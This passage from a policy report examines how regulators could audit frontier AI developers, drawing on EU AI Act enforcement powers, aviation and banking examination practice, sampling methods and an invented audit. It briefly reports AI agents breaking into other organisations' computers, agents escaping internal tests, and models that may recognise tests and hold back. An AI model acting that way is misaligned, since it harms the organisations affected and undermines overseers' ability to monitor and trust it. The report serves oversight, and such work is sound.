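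Yet the history Choi tells also supports the defence. After Congress gave NIST the job of developing federal computing standards in 1965, the agency issued only 27 in its first decade, mostly on simple matters such as magnetic tape and codes for counties. Each new standard took about three years, or five if NIST worked with an industry group. NIST invested heavily in standards for the programming language COBOL, but vendors and buyers moved to newer languages such as C. The Department of Defense made its own language, Ada, compulsory in 1987. Many projects ignored the rule, and the department dropped it in 1997. DO-178C has lasted longer, but its committee took more than six years to update the 1992 version. A law that named particular AI evaluations would probably go out of date faster than any of these.

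DO-178C shows that a standard can be specific and still let the technology change. Programmers can choose which language to use, but they must be able to prove specified things about the result. Choi also finds that NIST did well with narrow, testable standards, such as those for data formats and encryption. An AI regulator could start with similarly narrow rules about evaluations. Developers would have to identify the exact version they tested, set the pass mark before seeing the results, keep records of the runs they discarded, and have someone outside the development team check the scoring. Experts can agree on these rules even if they disagree about which evaluation is best, and an examiner could tell whether a company had complied.

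Such rules would not settle how dangerous a model must be before a company has to hold it back. Experts agree least on that question, and the company's own plan may be the only workable standard for now. Choi's criticism is weaker once a company has made specific commitments. If the company promises in its plan to fix serious flaws within 30 days, an examiner can hold it to that deadline and ask why it chose 30 days.

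### The US attestation scheme

The US government has already tried to make one of NIST's frameworks, the Secure Software Development Framework, a condition of selling to it. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending, told federal agencies to obtain a signed statement from each software supplier that it followed certain practices from the framework. MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements* recounts that the White House approved a common form in March 2024. Either the chief executive or an employee with the authority to bind the company signed it.

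In June 2025 the Trump administration withdrew a plan to write the collection of these forms into federal procurement rules. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that many in the industry saw this as a sign that the administration disliked the scheme. OMB ended the requirement on 23 January 2026. In the memo to agencies, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called the scheme "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still use the form and may require suppliers to list their software's components, but each agency now decides what assurance it needs.

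The memo gives no figures for the scheme's cost or its effect on security. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner wrote for the software security industry group SAFECode that the attestation was not "especially burdensome". The group's main concern was that the form covered only some of the framework's practices.

Enforcement was the bigger problem. Choi cites a 2024 article in which Lipner and two co-authors wrote that the government had so far shown "little capacity to enforce" its contractors' assurances. The government could cancel a contract or, in an extreme case, prosecute a supplier for a false claim, but only after someone discovered that the claim was false. The scheme is therefore weak evidence of how well the framework would work if examiners used it. Lipner expects any company with a mature security programme to produce evidence of its practices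 in its normal work, and an examiner could have compared that evidence with what the company had signed.

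## The legal power to see the record

Federal agencies that used the software attestation form received a signed statement from the supplier but usually had nothing to check it against. To check whether a developer's statement is true, an examiner needs a legal right to see the evidence behind it. Laws vary widely in how much access they grant.

### Degrees of access

The hypothetical developer discussed earlier tested whether its model could break into a company's network. From published summaries, an examiner might learn the model's success rate and the developer's limit. The examiner can check that the developer published what the law requires and that its statements are consistent, but will not learn about the simulated network's crashes.

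A right to request documents lets an examiner obtain the test plan, the signed approval and, if requested, the raw logs. These show the order of events and how the team counted the crashes. But the developer's own staff find and select the documents, and an examiner who has never heard of a second, worse series of tests is unlikely to ask for its results.

Interviews can fill some of these gaps. The engineer who scored the attempts can explain why they counted a crash as the model's failure, and whether a colleague objected. An examiner can also question two people separately and compare their accounts, though lawyers may have prepared both.

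An examiner with access to the model can repeat the test on a working network. But an examiner who uses the same connection as customers tests the model together with its filters and cannot be sure which version is answering. With access to the weights, source code and logs, the examiner could compare fingerprints of the released weights and the tested checkpoint to see whether they match, find out when someone last edited the scoring program, and look for test runs missing from the report.

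During an unannounced visit, inspectors can question staff on the spot and copy records before the developer has time to tidy them. They still need cooperation, especially if the records are stored on servers elsewhere. In December 2025 the European Commission carried out a four-day unannounced inspection of the online retailer Temu in Ireland, under the EU's law on foreign subsidies. According to the law firm Sorainen (2026), the Commission's preliminary view is that Temu failed to comply with several requests for information and documents, including some about its IT systems.

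### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting mainly through its AI Office, has been able to compel developers of general-purpose models to hand over their records. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can request the technical documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they send. Article 91 seems broad enough to cover raw test logs, reviewers' comments on code or the minutes of a release meeting, provided the Commission can show why it needs them.

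Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting the board of member states' representatives. It can do this to check compliance if the answers under Article 91 are insufficient. It can also investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it, without first requesting information under Article 91. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and may request access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, or by other means, "including source code".

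The Commission specified those other means in July 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. They include access to the model's weights and to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. An examiner might use that ability to switch off a safety filter and see what the model does without it. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and the developer may not impose technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation.

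Article 92 is written for testing a model, but a process audit also needs the history of how people made it. The regulation lists the infrastructure that hosts the model but not the cluster that trained it. The list is open-ended, so the Commission could argue for access to more. Otherwise, it has to request training logs, records of abandoned runs and the history of code changes under Article 91, which lets the developer's staff choose what to send.

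Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A developer can also offer commitments, and the Commission may make them binding and close the matter. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission use preliminary evidence of an infringement to keep a model off the market before it has opened proceedings for a fine. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman publicly mentioned recall as an option for extreme cases in September 2026.

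Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. Refusing documents or access carries the same maximum as breaking the Act's other rules on these models. This is sensible, because a lower maximum for refusal would give a company with damaging records a reason to withhold them. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

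### Inspections of AI systems

Articles 91 to 93 do not let the Commission enter a developer's offices or compel its engineers to answer questions in person. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" about internal testing and safeguards, but these articles do not oblige the developer to take part.

The amendments of July 2026 gave the AI Office those stronger powers over AI systems, the products that companies build around models. It now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot that a laboratory builds on its own model. It also supervises systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, such as AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, and systems for law enforcement, border management and the courts. The new Article 75a,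 in the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, contains the powers that Articles 91 to 93 lack.

| Power of the AI Office | General-purpose model | AI system it supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain documents | Yes | Yes |
| See source code | Yes, as part of an evaluation | Only if necessary and after other checks have failed |
| Question staff in person | No | Yes, during an inspection |
| Enter premises and seal rooms | No | Yes, if the premises are in the EU |
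| Charge a daily penalty for refusal | Article 101 sets no rate | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

A company with €20 billion in annual turnover takes in about €55 million a day, so the maximum daily penalty would be roughly €2.7 million. A daily penalty is probably a better way to obtain a missing file than a single fine after the investigation has ended.

An inspector who enters a laboratory's Dublin office to examine its chatbot may well find records about the underlying model. But Article 75a limits the use of anything collected to the purposes of the AI Act, and the inspection must concern the duties that apply to the chatbot itself. Until the high-risk rules apply, those duties come mostly from the Act's bans on certain practices and its transparency rules. An American laboratory may also keep few of its engineering records in Europe, although inspectors can examine relevant data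 in any storage medium.

### Access to high-risk systems

National market-surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of products such as toys and machinery, will supervise most other high-risk systems. Under Article 74, providers must give them full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data sets, where necessary for their work. This access can be remote where appropriate. An authority examining software that sorts job applicants could look for groups missing from the training data and check whether any test cases had also appeared in training.

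Source code is harder to obtain. The authority must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions: it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. An examiner who suspects an error in a scoring program may therefore have to try those tests and audits first. Article 92 sets no such conditions for general-purpose models.

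The EU's general law on market surveillance also gives the authorities powers, including the power to inspect without notice, buy products under a false name and take them apart. They will have little use for these powers over high-risk AI until the postponed duties apply, in December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The first requests

The Commission prefers to start informally. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a note on its AI Act help site, it calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and keeps the formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not sufficient. But its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests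 for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers.

The EU sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Most of the questions appear to have been about copyright. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

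The Commission also required some developers of the most advanced models to answer safety questions about how they prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said that some such developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

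These questions are about engineering practice, and an examiner could check the answers against records. If a developer says outside evaluators had three weeks with a model before release, the examiner can check the access logs for when the evaluators first and last used it. Nothing published so far indicates whether the Commission asked for such logs or accepted written descriptions.

The AI Office titled the letters "Simple request for information", which leaves some doubt about whether they are binding. Under the new rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. Article 91 does not distinguish simple requests from other requests, and it requires the developer to supply the information. Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not answering.

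OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during the summer. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found these documents insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises further questions that the Commission sent the two companies in November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. On 9 October, the scientific panel, whose alerts can lead to an evaluation, held a special meeting on loss of control and monitoring.

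Whether the Act covers the incidents is disputed. Constantin reports that lawyers think its exemption for research and testing before release excludes them. An agent that escapes during an internal test may run on an unreleased model. The Commission can reasonably answer that the same companies already sell powerful models in Europe, which they must protect and monitor, and that a failure in internal testing may reveal a security weakness affecting both released and unreleased models. But a developer could fairly object to a demand for the complete records of an unreleased model, and a court may eventually have to settle the dispute.

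Three European policy organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, criticise the arrangement more broadly in an open letter that Uuk describes. They point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and call on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

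The criticism is fair as a description of 2026. By early December, the Commission had not announced any use of its legal power to repeat a developer's evaluations, though four months is a short time. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares the AI Office's position with the early enforcement of the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, and the first proceedings under the law produced no fines in their first year. Christoph argues that platforms nevertheless took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission requesting information and publishing preliminary findings.

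### The American position

American authorities mostly see what developers are required to send them. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. They must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law gives the office no right to examine the models or the logs behind these summaries.

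A developer may also black out parts of the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the omissions as far as it can, and keep the full version for five years. The retention rule is useful because the state's attorney general, who enforces the law, could use general subpoena powers to demand the full version in an investigation, although the attorney general would need a reason to start one.

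In New York, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, known as DIGIT, will administer the RAISE Act from January 2027. Developers covered by the Act must register with DIGIT, report incidents to it and send it summaries of the risks from internal use. DIGIT can also write rules to carry out the Act, so it may require more from developers later. But the Act has no equivalent of Article 92, and DIGIT will start with the developers' reports and published frameworks.

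The federal government has less power to see the record. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in August 2024, when the centre had a different name, and agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. A willing developer may show CAISI material that it would fight to keep from an enforcement agency. But CAISI cannot require a developer to hand over a log after an accident or to answer its questions.

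Other federal agencies can compel answers on narrower subjects. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. The commission has no frontier safety standard for judging such answers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

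The state laws may not last. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for a federal law that would override many of them. The administration and much of the industry argue that companies cannot work under fifty sets of rules, while the states reply that Congress has offered nothing to replace theirs. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the outcome depends on Congress and the courts. Uuk reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. Congress is now probably less likely to override state laws without creating new federal duties.

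### Objections to deep access

A developer's training methods are very valuable to its competitors, and an examiner who has read one company's files may later work for another. EU law addresses this risk mainly through duties of secrecy. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need, protect it, and delete it when they no longer need it. Outside experts who evaluate a model take on similar duties. Before appointing them, the Commission must check their security arrangements and consider any contracts they have had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

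The Commission's file may also contain documents from rival companies, and a developer facing a fine has a right to see the evidence. Under the implementing regulation, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the unredacted files, and they may not share what they read with their client. The Commission can require them to read some or all of the documents at its own premises.

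Similar reading rooms could protect developers from leaks by the regulator. The Act already uses a version of this for police, immigration and asylum authorities that build their own high-risk systems. Their technical documentation stays on their premises, and only officials with the right security clearance may consult it or a copy. A frontier developer could let examiners read design documents and search logs on computers in its own building. The examiners would need to run their own searches, because if the developer chose the records, they would get no more than they do from a document request.

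Security is a more serious objection for the weights than for most documents. Anyone who copies the weights has the core of the product and can run it without the developer's monitoring, so a regulator that stored the weights of several frontier models would be an obvious target for spies and criminals. The regulator usually does not need to store them, because the examiner can run tests on the developer's computers and have the fingerprint of the weights calculated under supervision, so that no copy leaves the building.

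The implementing regulation makes this harder by allowing the Commission to require a developer to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access. This is reasonable because a developer that could see the examiner's questions could prepare the model for them. But the developer's security staff rely on the same logs to detect theft. A sealed log, held by someone independent and opened only after a suspected theft, might meet both needs, though the regulation does not mention one.

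Legal privilege, which keeps a client's communications with lawyers confidential, has received less attention. After an accident, a company may ask its lawyers to run the internal inquiry, then argue that the most candid account of what went wrong is privileged. Neither Articles 91 to 93 nor the implementing regulation mentions privilege. In competition cases, EU courts protect advice from independent lawyers qualified in Europe but not from a company's own lawyers, and the same approach would probably apply here. An examiner can still ask for the underlying logs, since a test result does not become privileged when a lawyer reads it.

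American companies also worry that if they show a privileged document to a regulator, they may lose the right to withhold it from people who are suing them. Congress removed this risk for banks, which can give privileged material to their supervisors without waiving the privilege against anyone else. An AI law could copy that rule, which would give developers one less reason to withhold documents from regulators.

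## Carrying out an examination, step by step

A frontier developer's engineering record can contain millions of entries, so even an examiner with access to all of it has to choose what to read. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2003) set out a method for examining aircraft software in an order to its staff. The order described four reviews, spread across a project so that reviewers could catch problems before the software was finished.

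### The four reviews of aircraft software

The reviewer compared the project with the objectives of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. If the developer failed to show that it met an objective, the reviewer recorded a "finding". The reviewer recorded a possible improvement that no objective required as an "observation", which the developer did not have to act on.

The planning review took place once the developer had written and checked most of its plans. The reviewer read the plans for development, testing, version control and quality assurance, together with the developer's rules for writing requirements, designs and code. There was little to sample at this stage. The reviewer mainly assessed whether a team that followed the plans would meet every objective. If a plan for Level A software had no method for measuring test coverage, the reviewer could make a finding before anyone had written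 much code.

Before the development review, the developer had to finish and check a representative part of the requirements, design and code, typically at least half. The reviewer traced some requirements through the design and code, and read problem reports and quality assurance records. They checked whether the team was following its plans. They would raise a finding if code matched no requirement or if a requirement was missing from the design.

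The verification review came when at least half of the testing data was ready. The reviewer sampled test cases, procedures and results, looked at how much of the code the tests had exercised, and asked whether the team had documented and controlled its test equipment. A typical finding would be a requirement without a test.

The final review followed the last build of the software. The reviewer mostly read two documents: an index identifying the exact version of every item and a summary of how the developer had complied. They checked that the developer had dealt with all problem reports and everything left over from earlier reviews. An unresolved problem could hold up certification.

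Reviewers also had a list of questions, the Software Review Job Aid, which the FAA released in 1998 and updated in 2003. The draft *Handbook for Object-Oriented Technology in Aviation (OOTiA)* (2004), which was never FAA policy, contains questions in a similar format for programs built from reusable units called objects. Reviewers would ask how the developer tracks the links between requirements, code and tests, whether one operation can accidentally override another, and whether any open problem report points to a safety problem. Most questions come with the number of a DO-178B objective, so a reviewer who gets a poor answer knows which objective to cite.

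Most of the checking happens in the middle of a project. For Level A airborne software, *Study on Technical Focuses and Sampling Coverage Strategy of Airborne Software Reviews* (Sun, Edwards and colleagues, 2022) assigns 14 objectives to the planning review, 43 to the development review, 28 to the verification review and 2 to the final review, counting some objectives more than once.

Under the 2003 order, the team leader contacted the developer at least six weeks before a visit and sent written notice at least four weeks before, suggesting that the developer assess itself first. The developer sent its plans at least ten working days before the visit. At the end, the team presented its findings and let the developer respond, and a report followed within six weeks. The team's notes listed every item it had read, with version and date, so that others could later reconstruct each finding. This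 procedure suits a company that wants a certificate and has reason to cooperate, but it would be a poor way to catch one that falsifies its records, because the company would have weeks to prepare.

### What the FAA uses now

The four reviews are no longer in the FAA's current order, 8110.49A, *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018). The agency deleted the detailed description of them in its *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) to give its staff more flexibility. Reviewers still read documents, interview staff, watch activities and sample data, but the number and scope of the reviews depend on the project. The FAA's list of guidance, *Software & Airborne Electronic Hardware*, includes 8110.49A but not the Job Aid. The Job Aid is also missing from the training materials on the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Software and Airborne Electronic Hardware* page, though neither page lists it as withdrawn.

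The staged reviews seem to have continued after the text describing them was withdrawn. Sun and colleagues compared the authorities of the United States, the EU, Australia and China and found that all of them use the reviews, although the study wrongly cites 8110.49A as the source of the American version. China's authority also checks that the system and its software are consistent before the planning review, and can add reviews of the software's maturity later.

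The current order includes optional worksheets for deciding how closely to watch a project. A project can score up to 212 points on 25 criteria, such as the developer's experience, its openness and the simplicity of the software. The lower the score, the more involved the FAA gets. A frontier AI developer would probably get none of the 25 points for experience in certifying aircraft software, and none of the 10 for avoiding new technology.

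The order also keeps a separate procedure, the conformity inspection, which ties a test result to a particular product. Before an official test, an inspector checks that staff took the right files from the controlled library, followed the approved instructions for building and loading the program, and set up the test as planned. Before a test flight, the inspector watches staff load the software onto the aircraft or examines the manufacturing records. A checksum, which works much like the fingerprint of a model's weights, can confirm that the right file arrived intact.

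### How bank examiners look at models

Bank examiners have more experience than aviation regulators with systems whose behaviour comes from data, since aircraft software follows instructions that people wrote or can at least read. A bank might use data on past loans to estimate a model that predicts which new borrowers will default. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on examining credit-scoring models as early as 1997. In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued broader guidance on model risk, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. Under this guidance, the agencies generally expected banks to have models validated by people who had neither built nor used them.

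The three main US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, but the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps its main ideas. Validators assess whether the model's design, data and assumptions make sense, compare its predictions with what happened, and monitor whether it still works as customers and markets change. They normally finish the initial validation before the bank first uses the model. If the bank urgently needs the model sooner, it should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider restricting its use.

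Suppose a bank's model predicted that 2% of new borrowers would default within a year, and 4% did. An examiner would ask when the bank noticed, what the validators recommended, and whether managers corrected the model or kept using it to make loans. The examiner therefore spends more time reviewing the bank's own checks than rebuilding the model. This saves a great deal of work, but the examination then depends on the quality of the validators.

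For that reason, the guidance calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who have technical skill, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. An examiner can judge skill and independence from qualifications and reporting lines. Standing is harder to judge, but the record should show how often the experts objected and what happened next. If they objected to ten models and the bank changed none, they probably had little influence.

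The new guidance is a much weaker basis for enforcement because it contains no enforceable standards, and a bank that ignores it will not face "supervisory criticism" for that reason alone. Regulators can still act if poor management of models breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving. They planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including these excluded kinds. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, also rescinded the 1997 credit-scoring guidance and the model-risk booklet in the agency's examination handbook.

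Comparing predictions with outcomes works well for loans because borrowers default every month. An AI developer could do the same for common failures, such as wrong answers to customers, but it can't calibrate a forecast of a catastrophe that has never happened. Effective challenge, meaning critical review by people independent of the developers, would be easier to apply to AI developers. An examiner could ask who outside the development team had the authority to stop a release, and whether that person had ever used it.

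### Techniques and what they can catch

*Can AI be Auditable?* lists the lack of standard tools and metrics among the obstacles to auditing AI. Examiners can still use older techniques from ordinary software, which work best on the parts of an AI system that people wrote.

Sun and colleagues recommend tracing requirements through the record in both directions. An examiner who works forwards from a requirement may discover that nobody implemented or tested it, and one who works backwards from a piece of code may find a feature that nobody asked for. NASA treats missing requirements as a sign that the finished software may not fully meet its goals. Tracing works well for finding gaps in a known chain, but it won't reveal a risk that nobody wrote down or acted on.

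Comparing documents with system logs can expose backdating. If a report dates a test to 2 April but the computers first loaded that version of the model on 5 April, the report or the log is wrong. The examiner needs to know where each date comes from. In Git, the most widely used version control program, programmers can set the date on a change themselves, so the server's record of when the change arrived is better evidence. A mismatch can also have an innocent explanation, such as a move to a new document system that gave every file the same date.

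Interviewing engineers separately helps the examiner find written procedures that they don't follow. If three engineers describe three different ways of approving a release, they probably aren't following the written procedure. Interviews will not reveal a mistake that all the engineers share. The examiner should ask mostly about facts that can be checked against the record, such as who chose the pass mark, and have engineers demonstrate their work on screen.

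By watching staff rerun a test, an examiner can find undocumented steps, missing files and manual corrections. With conventional software, the second result should normally match the first. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the examiner has to allow for chance. If a model succeeds in 11% of its attacks on average, two honest runs of 200 attacks each would differ by six percentage points or more about one time in twenty. A small difference is therefore not evidence of cheating. Even when the results match closely, the test may not measure the right thing.

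The examiner can check that the reviewed code is the code in the product by rebuilding the program from its source and comparing the result with the program in the product. Any unexplained difference could come from an unreviewed change. The comparison requires the same tools and settings as the original build, which is one reason DO-178B has developers keep an index of them. An examiner could rebuild an AI company's data filters or scoring programs this way, but usually not a large model's weights. Repeating the whole training run would usually cost too much, and tiny differences in the order of calculations could produce different weights. It may be more practical to repeat a short stretch of training between two saved checkpoints and see whether the result is close to the later one.

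Automated code analysis searches source code for suspicious patterns without running it. In the hypothetical hacking test, a tool might flag an instruction that counts every error as an unsuccessful attack, which would explain why 60 crashes were recorded as failures by the model. These tools raise many false alarms, and they can't determine whether the test itself was sensible. Examiners could have a language model read code and logs on a much larger scale, but they would need to confirm what it flagged and should probably avoid using the developer's own model.

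### How many records to read

The FAA calls sampling the primary means of assessing compliance. In its order, it asks for a "representative" set of data but gives no sample size. The sample size is simple to calculate if the examiner chooses records at random.

Suppose a share *p* of the records is defective. The chance that one randomly chosen record is sound is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* records in a large collection are sound is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one defective record, the examiner needs to bring that second figure down to 5%:

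(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Share of records that are defective | Records to read |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If a small share *p* of the records is defective, the examiner has to read roughly 3 divided by *p* randomly chosen records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one defective record. A small collection requires fewer. If 4 records in a set of 400 are defective, the examiner has to read 211, rather than the 299 needed for a very large collection with the same share of defects.

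An examiner who finds no defects in a sample of 59 records has good grounds to think that fewer than 5% of the records are defective. In a collection of 10,000, that could still mean several hundred defective records. The calculation assumes that the examiner recognises every defect. An examiner who misses half of them needs 119 records to have the same chance of spotting one when 5% are defective. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice commit to providing five random samples per evaluation. If 5% of samples were defective, those five would include a defective one only 23% of the time.

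The formula fails if the developer chooses the sample. If 50 of 1,000 test records are defective, a developer that wants to hide them can hand over 59 of the other 950, which cuts the examiner's chance of seeing a defect from about 95% to zero. Honest staff can produce the same result, because when they need to find good examples quickly, they will naturally pick complete and tidy files.

The examiner should obtain a list of all the records, number them, and draw the sample with a random number generator. A developer can leave records off the list, so the examiner also needs to check the total against a source that the staff who compiled the list cannot edit, such as the computing system's log of completed jobs.

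Random sampling is good for estimating how often routine work goes wrong, but it is a poor way to find a single serious failure. If only one of 10,000 records shows that a manager overruled a safety test, a random sample of 299 has only a 3% chance of including it. For the most serious risks, the examiner should read the whole chain of records instead of a sample.

### A worked example: did a release follow the safety framework?

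The following examination is invented. It returns to the hypothetical developer that tested whether its model could break into a company's network and approved the release on 9 April. Suppose its published safety framework contains four promises:

- to test every new model's hacking ability before release
- to release a model only if fewer than 15% of its attacks on a simulated network succeed
- to repeat the test if the model changes materially afterwards
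- to have someone outside the development team check the scoring.

In September, an examiner begins checking whether the company kept them. The examiner can demand documents, question staff separately and run tests on the company's computers. EU law does not yet give the AI Office all of these powers over general-purpose models. Steps marked "AI only" have no counterpart in the FAA's reviews.

1. **Document request.** Four weeks before the visit, the examiner asks for the framework as it stood on 9 April, the test plan, the signed approval and a list of every evaluation run since 1 February. The letter also tells the company to stop deleting logs.

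2. **Checking the list.** The company lists 1,212 runs, but the program that assigns jobs to its computers recorded 1,240. Of the 28 missing runs, 27 stopped within a minute. The other is a complete hacking test from 30 March in which 36 of 200 attacks succeeded, or 18%. An engineer explains that someone had left a file of hints on the simulated network by mistake. The logs show the model opening this file before most of its successful attacks, so the examiner accepts the explanation but notes the omission.

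3. **Sampling.** The examiner draws 59 of the 1,240 runs at random and checks whether each record identifies the version tested. Three do not. The share in the full set is probably somewhere between 1% and 14%.

4. **Following the hacking risk.** The approval relied on one test, so the examiner reads the logs of all 200 attacks by checkpoint 41 and finds the 60 crashes. The success rate is 11% if they count as failures and 15.7% without them, but if every crashed attack would have succeeded, it would be 41%. The test plan has no rule for crashes.

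5. **Identifying the released model.** Company staff calculate the fingerprint of the released weights while the examiner watches. It matches checkpoint 43. The company had trained the model for three more days after the test to make it friendlier.

6. **Interviews.** The chief risk officer says that they believed they were approving the tested model. An engineer, interviewed separately, says that they announced the new checkpoint in the release team's chat on 7 April. The chat log confirms this, and also shows that the chief risk officer was not a member of the group.

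7. **Rerunning the test (AI only).** The examiner has each checkpoint attack a repaired network 400 times. Checkpoint 41 succeeds 64 times (16%) and checkpoint 43 succeeds 92 times (23%). If the two were equally capable, a gap this large would occur only about once in 80 comparisons. Reruns exist in aviation too, but they don't normally require statistics to compare two versions of the same program.

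8. **Looking for signs that the model recognised the test (AI only).** The examiner makes the network look more like that of an ordinary business and runs another 400 attacks with checkpoint 43. It succeeds 100 times (25%), which is close enough to 23% to be chance. The examiner has no evidence that the model held back, although it may have recognised both networks as tests.

9. **Searching the training data (AI only).** The examiner looks for passwords and solutions from the simulated network and finds none. A leak would have made the model look more dangerous than it was, so it would have mattered less here than in a test of good behaviour.

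10. **Exit briefing and report.** The examiner presents the draft findings, gives the company two weeks to respond, and then writes the report.

| Promise | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Logs of the test on 2 April | Met |
| Fewer than 15% of attacks succeed | 22 successes and 60 crashes in 200 attacks; no test of checkpoint 43 before release | Compliance not shown |
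| Repeat the test after a material change | Fingerprint, chat log and rerun | Not met |
| Outside check of the scoring | Signed check of 8 April; access log showing that the reviewer opened the raw results | Met |

The examiner reports the 28 missing runs and the records without a version number as observations, because the framework contains no promise about either. For the 15% limit, the examiner follows the FAA's approach and requires the developer to show that it complied. The examiner does not have to prove that the true rate in April was above 15%.

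The company disputes the third finding. It says that three days of training to change the model's tone was not a "material" change, a word its framework doesn't define. It also says that nobody knew in April that the training had affected the model's hacking ability. The examiner accepts that nobody knew but keeps the finding, because the company could have found out by repeating the test.

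## The medical-device regulator: reviewing files, inspecting firms, and a trial of certifying firms

In the invented examination, one examiner read the developer's documents, questioned its staff and tested its model. The US Food and Drug Administration splits similar work on medical devices between reviewers, who read a company's file before a product goes on sale, and investigators, who visit the company. From 2017 to 2022 it also tried appraising software companies themselves, hoping it could then review their products less closely. The agency had little experience of judging software when a series of radiation accidents in the 1980s forced it to start.

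### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25 treated cancer with a beam of electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, three of whom died from the complications. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from government files and lawsuits. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had fitted an earlier model, the Therac-20, with separate circuits and mechanical locks that kept the beam off if the settings were unsafe. On the Therac-25, AECL relied mostly on software to do this.

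In Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and because of a programming error, part of the software missed corrections made during that time. The beam then came on with mismatched settings. A patient who should have received 180 rads (a unit of radiation dose) probably received between 16,500 and 25,000. The Therac-20's software contained the same error, but on that machine it only blew fuses.

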